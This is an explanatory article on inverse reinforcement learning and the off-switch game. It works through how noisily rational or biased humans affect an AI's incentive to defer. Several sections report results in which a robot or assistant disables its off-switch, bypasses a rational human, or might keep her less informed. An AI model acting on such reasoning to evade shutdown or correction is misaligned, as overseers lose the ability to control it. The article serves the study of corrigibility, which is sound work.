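# Learning human rationality and human reward together, and what it does to an AI's willingness to be switched off

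## Reward, planning and what behaviour can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals, expressed as a reward, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward, which is a function that scores states and actions, and searching for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) relate IRL to the study of revealed preferences in economics and list uses ranging from explaining animal behaviour to training machines on human demonstrations.

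The method is also relevant to whether people can keep control of an AI system. People find it hard to write down everything they want from a machine, which is one reason to let it learn their goals by watching them. Such a machine may have a reason to let a person switch it off, because her wish to do so is evidence about her goals. The strength of that evidence depends on how well her decisions serve her interests, which the machine usually also has to estimate from her behaviour.

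A household robot proposes to throw out a box of old papers in the hallway, and its owner presses the stop button. The papers may matter to her, in which case the robot should leave the box alone. She may also have mistaken it for another box, or she may press stop whenever anything is about to leave the house and regret the clutter afterwards. The robot observes the same press in all three cases, so it cannot tell from the press alone why she stopped it.

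### Reward, policy and planner

The owner's reward scores each state and action by how good it is for her, such as the box being kept, the box being gone, or an evening spent looking for a lost document. Her policy specifies what she does in every situation, including those that have not come up yet, and it is the most that observation can reveal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if the robot watched her for long enough in every situation, the frequencies of her choices would settle on her policy. After that, more watching in the same surroundings would add nothing. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so that the remaining uncertainty cannot be due to a shortage of data.

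Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a person's reward into their policy the planner. They model it as a function p that takes in a reward R and returns a policy π, so p includes all of the person's skill, carelessness and bias. A planner and a reward form a decomposition of the observed policy if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π. One decomposition of the press in the hallway is that she values the papers and chooses carefully. Another is that she would like an empty hallway and presses stop out of habit.

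A reward is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by treating a source of data as a function f of the true reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the robot needs the reward only to compute some g(R), such as the best action in this hallway, this ambiguity is harmless whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). A wrong reward that yields the right actions is good enough for a robot that only imitates its owner, but not for one that has to know what she wants.

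### The noisily rational person

Most IRL methods assume a planner and solve for the reward. The commonest assumption, apart from perfect rationality, is that the person is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational: she chooses better actions more often, but not always. In state s she picks action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/β),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward she can expect if she takes it now and chooses optimally from then on. The noise level β is zero in the limit of a perfectly rational person and grows as her choices become more random. (Skalse and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse of this number.)

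Suppose pressing stop is worth 1 to the owner and letting the robot carry on is worth 0. With β = 0.2, the two exponentials are e⁵ ≈ 148 and 1, so she presses stop 99.3 per cent of the time. With β = 2, they are about 1.65 and 1, so she presses it only 62 per cent of the time.

The same calculation can be used in reverse to infer her preference from her choice. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that stopping is one point better or one point worse for her. After she presses the off switch once, the robot is 99.3 per cent sure that stopping is better if it assumes β = 0.2, but only 62 per cent sure if it assumes β = 2. The formula depends only on the ratio of the value difference to β, so strong preferences with sloppy choices look like weak preferences with precise ones, which becomes a problem when β is unknown.

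Calling the randomness "error" is an interpretation. Economists use the same formula in models of dynamic discrete choice, where the person makes no mistakes and always takes the best option. Her choices look random because each option carries a momentary gain or loss that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and a standard noisy-choice model from machine learning generate the same behaviour when their scales match. An observer therefore can't tell from the owner's choices whether, when she let the box go, she made a mistake or had a reason that evening.

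### Noise and bias

Random error averages out. If a person with β = 2 presses stop on ten separate occasions out of ten, the presses together give as much evidence as one press from a person with β = 0.2, and the robot reaches the same 99.3 per cent confidence. An owner who presses out of habit will also press ten times out of ten. A robot that treats each of her presses as an independent, noisy sign of her wishes will become 99.3 per cent sure that she wants to keep papers she would be glad to lose. More data makes this robot more confident but no more accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that repeated suboptimal actions distort any inference that assumes noisy rationality.

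A systematic bias is a regular, rather than random, departure from the best choice. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. She wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. A noisy model treats mistakes as random and doesn't specify their direction, so we can't use it to determine whether she underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

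An observer who knows that people tend to underestimate such tasks can correct for it, but one who assumes the wrong bias may do damage. Shah and colleagues imagine an observer who attributes the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight rewards that are close at hand. He might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine trying to help her would then delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

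Noisy optimality is still the usual assumption, although Skalse and Abate note that data from real people differ observably from data simulated under it. They also doubt that any model of human choice will ever be free of error, since building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

### Many rewards for one policy

Even when the correct planner is known, behaviour only partly determines the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. They chose among these rewards with a rule of thumb, picking the one under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) instead asked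 which parts of the ambiguity matter and which of them an experimenter can remove.

Some of the ambiguity about reward is a matter of units. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, does not change which choices are optimal in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity and recommend ignoring it.

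Their proof assumes a process that never ends, which matters for a robot with an off-switch. Suppose a designer treats switching the robot off as the end of the process, worth zero from then on. Let the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward for each step of delay, be 0.9. Adding 1 to the reward for every step the robot is on then adds 1/(1 − γ) = 10 to the value of staying on forever and nothing to the value of being off. Adding this constant is harmless only if the designer also scores the states in which the robot is off, as he should, because the owner's life continues in them.

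A completely flat reward causes more trouble in theory than in practice. If the owner were indifferent to everything, any behaviour would be optimal for her, so observing a person who is assumed to act optimally can never rule out indifference. Amin and Singh do not require an algorithm to recognise this case. The noisily rational model rules it out more directly, because under that model an indifferent owner would choose evenly at random rather than reliably press stop.

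Potential-based shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing the best policy. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for any state in which the process ends. It then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose a box in the study has potential 5, a box in the hallway has potential 0, and γ is 0.9. Carrying the box into the study then adds 4.5 to the reward, each further step with the box there subtracts 0.5, and carrying it out again subtracts 5. Over any route, the discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the total reward of every plan from that state changes by the same amount.

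For a noisily rational person, shaping is the only ambiguity that remains. Cao and colleagues study a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the value of an action takes into account the person's noisy choices later on. They assume that the observer knows both the noise level and the discount factor, and show that for any value function over the states, exactly one reward fits both that function and the observed policy. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent facts, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so one number per state is left free. Kang traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who also showed that an observer who knows the reward of one action in every state can work out the rest, though that knowledge has to come from something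 other than the behaviour.

Shaping does no harm while the robot plans in the environment where it learned the reward, but it can cause problems when the robot uses that reward elsewhere. Suppose the robot has attached the extra 4.5 points to the action "carry the box to the study" rather than to the box's arrival there. In a house where the study door is locked, the action fails and the box stays in the hallway, but the robot still collects 4.5 points for every attempt.

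Observing behaviour in a second environment can expose such a mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, determine a reward over states and actions up to an added constant, provided they differ enough. If they differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the reward. If the reward depends on the state an action leads to, changing the environment cannot reveal the shaping, because shaping of this form preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor. A robot that keeps that discount factor therefore loses nothing from the shaping.

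The last of the familiar ambiguities comes from seeing an agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. Its paths fit an agent that values only x, but they also fit one that values square y somewhat less than x. Moving the walls distinguishes between the two explanations. In one rearranged maze the agent's path shows that y has value, and in another the agent prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the best square was worth 10 points, the best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 points on some square.

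An experimenter who can design environments at will needs surprisingly few of them to infer an agent's reward. Amin and Singh first let the agent choose between pairs of states until the best and the worst emerge. They then offer it each remaining state for certain against a lottery between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. They concede that nobody has such complete control over a real environment. Most IRL work has used a single fixed environment, as Amin, Jiang and Singh observe in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They add that cooperative IRL, a framework in which a person and a robot act together and the person can try to show the robot what she wants, also considered only one task and left the ambiguity about the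 reward in place.

All of these remedies take the planner as known. Amin and Singh assume an agent that chooses perfectly, and Cao and colleagues assume noise of a known form and strength. The robot in the hallway doesn't know its owner's planner. Even if it proposes to remove other boxes from other rooms, an owner who presses stop by habit will behave the same way as one who treasures everything she has. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count unknown rationality as a further source of ambiguity. They argue that watching the person in more environments won't necessarily remove this ambiguity, and that a robot that guesses wrong can serve her almost arbitrarily badly.

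## How human rationality enters the off-switch game

Suppose the robot in the hallway did know its owner's planner and could work out how likely she is to press stop for any value the papers might have to her. It still wouldn't know what the papers are worth to her. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a robot would leave its off-switch working. Their answer depends on how unsure the robot is about the person's reward and how closely her decisions follow it. It also assumes the robot is right about how she decides. If the robot is wrong or unsure about this, it can reach quite different conclusions.

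### The moves and the payoffs

The game has one robot, one human and one action the robot could take, such as throwing out the box. U is the value of that action to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

The robot moves first. It can act at once, for example by disabling the off-switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell the human what it proposes and wait. She then either lets it proceed, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0. The robot's only aim is to serve her interests, so both players receive the same payoff.

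Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U proceed. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] to the robot, where E stands for the average over its beliefs about U. Without her, the robot would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. The deference incentive is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot waits if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it acts without asking when E[U] is above zero and switches itself off when E[U] is below zero. Only acting without asking threatens human control.

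If π didn't depend on U, the human would press the switch with the same probability whatever the action was worth, and the robot would learn nothing about U from her choice. Waiting would then give the robot some fraction of E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot that treats the human as an ordinary part of its environment never has a positive reason to wait for her.

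### A human who never errs

A rational human lets the action proceed exactly when U is zero or more, so π(U)U equals max(U, 0). This quantity is always at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is strictly positive.

For example, suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that clearing the hallway is worth 3 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −5, because the papers matter. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. If the robot waits, a rational owner stops it in the bad case, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Δ is therefore 1, which is the expected harm that she prevents. If the robot were 99 per cent sure that clearing the hallway was good, Δ would be only 0.05. Even a small drawback to asking, such as the owner's annoyance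 at the interruption, could then outweigh it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem of decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value. Someone who checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella can't expect to do worse by checking, because she can ignore the forecast. In the game, the robot learns from a rational human's choice whether U is positive or negative, which is the only fact it needs.

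The comparison holds only if the human is rational. A robot that waits must accept the human's decision, so a human who chooses badly can leave it worse off than if it had never asked. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) also questions the assumptions about the robot, arguing that an AI agent might not value learning and that even one that does might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and agents that follow some other rules for choosing under risk would turn down free evidence.

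### A robot that is certain what she wants

If the robot is sure of U, it has no need to average over U, and the incentive becomes Δ = Uπ(U) − max(U, 0). For a positive U this is −U(1 − π(U)), the value lost when she stops a good action. For a negative U it is Uπ(U), the harm done when she lets a bad one proceed. (The paper swaps these two cases, but its conclusion is correct.) Neither expression can be positive, and each is zero only if she is certain to choose correctly.

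If a robot is certain that an empty hallway is worth 3 to its owner, and knows that she lets such actions proceed 95 per cent of the time, it expects to lose 0.15 by asking her, because there is a 5 per cent chance that she will stop it. A conventional AI agent also takes the reward it was given as correct, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch unless the human is perfectly rational, in which case it is indifferent.

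### Weighing her mistakes against the robot's uncertainty

In some cases a machine shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off-switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, which is to drive safely to the school. If something were wrong with its driving, the toddler would be unlikely to understand the problem or respond sensibly. The argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

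To compare the robot's uncertainty with the human's mistakes, they assume that she is noisily rational. With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Their second theorem then gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction).

The slope of π, written π′, is how quickly the chance that she lets the action proceed rises as the action gets better for her. A correction is a choice that overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so she corrects it by pressing stop. If μ is negative, it would have switched itself off, so she corrects it by telling it to go ahead.

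The proof uses a standard fact about normal distributions, that E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. When μ is positive, the robot's alternative to waiting is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses stop. When μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so nothing is subtracted, and μE[π(U)] is −|μ| times the probability that she says yes.

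The term |μ| Pr(correction) is the average loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U, as with the lightning strike. The term σ²E[π′(U)] is the covariance between the value of the action, U, and the chance that she allows it, so it measures how much her choices depend on U. The robot defers when the second term is larger than the first.

The loss from corrections can only lower Δ, so the robot can gain by deferring only if E[π′] is positive, meaning that the owner is, on average, more likely to let an action proceed when it is better for her. If she presses stop out of habit, her π is flat and E[π′] is zero, so the robot has no reason to wait for her, however unsure it is about what she wants. If she has confused the two buttons and stops good plans more often than bad ones, E[π′] is negative and deferring to her is even worse.

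For a noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. It is small if β is large, because her choices then depend little on U. It is also small if the robot can predict her answer almost perfectly, because her answer then gives it little new information. When μ = 0, the robot has no best guess for her to overrule, and waiting is best for any finite β.

### A worked example

The average of the logistic curve has no simple formula, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ instead. A normal curve of nearly the same shape makes the calculation easy. Let π(U) = Φ(U/τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The human then behaves as if she misjudged U by a random error with standard deviation τ and let the action proceed whenever the misjudged value was positive. Around U = 0, a human with τ = 1 responds to changes in U about as sharply as a logistic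 human with β = 0.63. Writing s for √(σ² + τ²) and φ for the standard normal bell curve, we get

Δ = (σ²/s) φ(μ/s) − |μ| Φ(−|μ|/s).

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives a more general formula that also allows for uncertainty about the value of doing nothing.

When μ = σ = 1, the robot expects the action to be worth 1 and thinks it is 84 per cent likely to be good. The table gives the results for three levels of human noise, with each figure rounded separately.

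| Noise τ | How often she chooses correctly | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\| Pr(correction) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.230 | 0.217 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.020 |

The robot stops deferring at a noise level of about 0.88. A human with τ = 1 chooses correctly 82 per cent of the time, but the robot would be right 84 per cent of the time if it went ahead without deferring to her. Most of the change in Δ comes from the value lost through corrections. At τ = 1 she presses stop in 24 per cent of cases instead of 16, and many of the extra presses block actions that would have been good for her.

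Greater uncertainty in the robot can make up for the noise in her decisions. If σ is 2 instead of 1, with μ and τ still at 1, Δ rises from −0.02 to 0.32, because the robot now believes that very bad outcomes are quite possible, and a noisy human still catches most of those. In the toddler example, the car is much more certain and the human much noisier. With μ = 1, σ = 0.3 and τ = 3, Δ is about −0.36, so the car would expect to lose more than a third of the trip's value by offering the switch.

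### The cost of making the robot less sure

A designer might respond to these results by making every robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for customers he hasn't met. He knows how their tastes vary, and he expects each customer to give the robot a noisy indication of what she wants. He could make the robot more uncertain about U by programming it to treat that indication as less reliable than it is.

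In their simulations, the robot's incentive to wait grew as it became less sure. Customers received the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and less when it was more uncertain than that. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that is too unsure of a customer's tastes is also bad at choosing which action to propose. They expect the problem to grow as AI systems make more complex decisions.

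The worked example shows a small version of this loss. With μ = σ = τ = 1, the robot should act, because waiting lowers the payoff by 0.02 on average. If the designer makes it believe that σ is 2, it calculates a Δ of 0.32 and waits. Its owner keeps control over the robot but loses an average of 0.02 per decision. Keeping control may well be worth that loss, but the game's payoffs don't include the value of control.

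### Other models of a fallible human

The theorem with μ and σ assumes a normally distributed belief, and the examples also assume that the human's errors follow a smooth curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. Since the human has only two options, any mistake means choosing the worse one. The paper therefore models a fallible human as someone who maximises her utility with some probability and otherwise minimises it. This allows it to apply standard game theory, which assumes that every player is rational, to a fallible human.

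Five numbers then determine what the robot should do. They are the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that she chooses correctly in each of those two cases. It follows from their definitions that the robot should act without asking, rather than wait, when

P(good) × P(she errs, if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she is right, if bad) × average harm.

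The left side is what the robot loses when she blocks good actions, and the right side is the harm she prevents by blocking bad ones. The formula needs two probabilities for her rationality, one for good actions and one for bad, because a single one can mislead. In the earlier example, the owner gains 3 from an empty hallway with probability 0.8 and loses 5 with probability 0.2. If she chooses correctly nine times in ten in either case, asking her gives up 0.24 and prevents 0.9 of harm, so the robot should wait. If she instead presses stop nine times in ten whatever the plan is, she still blocks nine bad plans in ten, but asking her gives up 2.16 to prevent the same 0.9 of harm, so the robot should go ahead without her.

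Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who minimises her own utility is counterintuitive. With two options, this seems to me mostly an objection to how the mistake is described, because a person who makes a mistake has picked the worse option.

 Their other objection has more force: the robot in that model is handed its beliefs and never learns anything from the human's preferences.

In the paper's own version of the game, the human first sends the robot a message made up of choices she has made between pairs of options. In one example, she compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate her utility for every recipe, with a margin of uncertainty, and then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to her usual one or ask her. Her comparisons and her final decision are subject to the same kind of random error, and the robot knows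 how large that error tends to be.

The results agree with those of the original game. If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes errors and the robot is certain of her utility, deferring is never the best choice. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on the numbers, as in the worked example. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the robot to defer to a fallible human. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a human who makes no random errors but can't tell apart two options of nearly equal value.

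They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility and 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty in different ways did defer, and behaved similarly. Benavoli and colleagues take this as a reason to build AI systems that represent uncertainty, even approximately. The simulation illustrates the theorem more than it independently tests it, since a robot with a single estimate behaves as if it were certain.

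If sending a message lowers the payoff, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers to her, even if she is perfectly rational. Without that loss, deferring would at best match the robot's alternative, so any loss makes deferring worse. The resulting advice to people who value the off-switch is not to penalise the robot for asking.

A person can also look less rational than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare, such as a career and a friendship. If she has to answer anyway, she may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time. The robot sees the same inconsistency that errors would produce. In the off-switch game, that apparent noise lowers the robot's incentive to defer to her, although she has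 made no mistake.

### A rational human who lacks information

In all these versions the human knows what the action is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in practice she and the robot may know different things about the world, and that this is one reason to want an off-switch even on a robot that knows her reward exactly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human is perfectly rational but she and the AI each see only part of the facts.

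In their main example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

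| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected payoff rises to 7/4. This is the only optimal arrangement, and under it the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human in half of all cases.

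This follows from the formula for Δ. When the assistant sees old code, it knows that the code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. If it asked her, she would refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. Both answers are the opposite of what would be good for her, so Δ is −1.5. When the assistant sees new code, her answers are right on both versions and Δ is 2.5. She reasons flawlessly in every case, but to the assistant her choices about old code look like those of someone who has confused the two buttons.

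If the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, which generalises the result of the original game. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues prove that between these extremes, deference doesn't always increase as the human learns more or the AI learns less.

In a variant of the example, there are three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the best arrangement has the assistant always ask, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, the best arrangement has it ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Better information allows a more profitable division of labour, which in this case leaves her with fewer decisions. In other examples, an AI defers less when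 it knows less.

Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, but this isn't guaranteed when the channel is limited. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes its best behaviour from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. In optimal play, more information or communication never lowers the expected payoff, so the human's payoff can rise even as the AI defers less.

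These arrangements work partly because the request itself carries information. A woman who knows her assistant's policy can infer from being asked that the code is new. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides as if the request carried no information. Experiments on strategic games suggest this is realistic when players can't coordinate beforehand. The odd effects on deference remain in this case, and giving the human more information can now also lower the payoff, so an AI that could choose what she sees might have a reason to keep her less informed.

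These proofs show that such games exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often real situations resemble them. Their games last a single round and have no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues also note that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. An assistant that acts without her approval to raise the payoff from 1 to 7/4 serves her well only if the numbers in the table are right.

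## The proof that behaviour does not separate planner from reward

In the off-switch game, the robot always knows how its owner's choices follow from her reward. A real robot must infer both her reward and her planner, the process that turns her reward into choices, from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't do this without further assumptions, however long it watches her.

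### Knowing everything she would do

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already posed a simplified version of the problem in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Suppose a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable account of what she wants, even an approximate one. This version is "easy" because data and computation are not limited, but Christiano thought that researchers had made very little headway on it.

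A robot with such a table could copy its owner perfectly, leaving alone every box that she would have left alone but also repeating all her mistakes. Christiano is concerned with machines that have to make better decisions than people do. Such a machine needs to know which parts of a person's behaviour serve her goals and which parts are errors. Making the model of her behaviour more accurate doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model would only reproduce the table. He concluded that the model of her errors is "the main affair" in IRL, though researchers tend to treat it as an afterthought.

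Armstrong and Mindermann start from the same generous premise and also assume that the observer knows how the environment works. The policy π assigns one action to every state, a reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every state and action pair, and a planner is any function from rewards to policies. The policies in the proof have no randomness or memory, mainly for convenience, since the description of a state can include everything that has happened so far.

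### Every reward fits some planner

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. An owner with that planner would press stop over the box of papers whether she treasured or loathed them. The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward. The owner's behaviour therefore rules out no reward, and rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

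A robot might not need to rule anything out, if her behaviour at least made some rewards more probable than others. To update its beliefs, the robot needs the probability of the policy given each reward, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The sum runs over all planners p, so the robot can't compute it until it has decided how likely each planner is. If it treats them all as equally likely, it learns nothing about the reward from the owner's policy. Suppose the owner faces two situations with two possible actions in each, and so has four possible policies, and the robot is considering a finite list of rewards. For any reward on the list, exactly a quarter of all planners turn it into the policy that the robot observed. The observation therefore multiplies the probability of every reward by one quarter, which leaves the robot's beliefs about the reward unchanged.

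Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's is–ought problem. Nobody can derive what ought to be from facts about what is, unless a premise connects the two. Here the facts are the owner's actions, and the missing premise is P(p).

### Half of the worst possible loss

A robot that can't identify the reward might still look for a cautious course of action that does tolerably well whatever the reward is. There are strict limits to how well this can work, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had shown for the related problem of machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot can't conclude that the shower reading is the wrong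 one, because the low reading for baking cakes might be wrong instead. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly treat a person's policy as a distorted version of the policy that would be best for her.

The theorem concerns regret, which is the total reward of the best course of action minus the total reward of the one the robot takes. Whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any behaviour could produce under any reward function.

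The proof pairs each reward R, on a scale from 0 to 1, with its opposite, 1 − R. Over t steps, the robot's totals under these two rewards always add up to t. The proof uses the R with the largest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst possible total, m. If the robot earns G under R, its regret is M − G. Under 1 − R, it earns t − G and the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

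Suppose the robot has to decide about ten boxes. The owner gains either one point for each box the robot keeps or one point for each box it removes, and the robot doesn't know which. If it keeps all ten, it may lose ten points. If it keeps five and removes five, it is certain to lose exactly five, and no other choice has a better worst case. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) derives a similar bound for regret as a share of the attainable value. In its example, a machine doesn't know which of two states carries the reward. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the value in either case.

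These are worst-case bounds. A robot that thinks its owner is far more likely to want to keep her boxes than not will keep them, and if it is right it will lose nothing. But it can't have got that confidence from her behaviour alone, because Theorem 1 shows that her behaviour is compatible with every reward.

Theorems of this type are called "no free lunch" theorems, after results showing that no optimisation method beats the others on every possible problem. They surprise few specialists, since an observer shouldn't expect to learn anything without making assumptions. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS submission found little in this part that Everitt and colleagues hadn't already proved, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their second result, about simplicity.

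### Five explanations of two presses

The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 is obviously artificial, so an example helps to show the alternatives to a sensible explanation. Suppose the owner finds the robot about to throw out her old papers, and later finds it about to throw out a pile of newspapers she has finished with. Each time she can press stop or let it carry on, and she presses stop both times.

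A plausible explanation is that she needs the papers, would be slightly better off without the newspapers, and has a habit of pressing stop that works like a bonus of 0.5 for that action. The table compares this explanation with four others. The numbers are the rewards for pressing stop and for letting the robot carry on.

| Planner and reward | Papers: stop / carry on | Newspapers: stop / carry on | Best outcome for her under this reward |
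|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible pair: she picks the better action after adding 0.5 to "stop" | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 | Papers stay, newspapers go |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | None: nothing matters to her |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what she did | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Both stay |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Both go |
| Negated pair: the plausible planner and reward with their signs reversed | −1 / 0 | 0 / −0.4 | Papers go, newspapers stay |

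All five pairs predict the same two presses. Between them, they recommend every possible treatment of the two piles.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the last four pairs for any policy. The indifferent planner ignores the reward and produces the observed policy directly, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It reproduces the owner's behaviour if the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she did in each state and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it reproduces the same behaviour if the observer negates that reward. These three are the degenerate pairs, which fit the policy only because they restate it, either as a rule she follows for no reason or as a goal of behaving exactly as she does.

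The negated pair is as detailed as the plausible one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Giving −p the reward −R reverses the sign twice and produces p(R), the policy the robot observed. In the table, this pair describes an owner who wants the papers gone and systematically works against her own wishes. A robot that believed this would treat her pressing stop as a reason to go ahead.

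### A preference for short descriptions

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they generally prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. An indifferent planner paired with an elaborate, arbitrary reward fits the owner's behaviour, but the reward doesn't affect what the planner does, so a preference for simplicity would rightly discard this explanation. One might hope that the same preference would discard every explanation except the sensible one.

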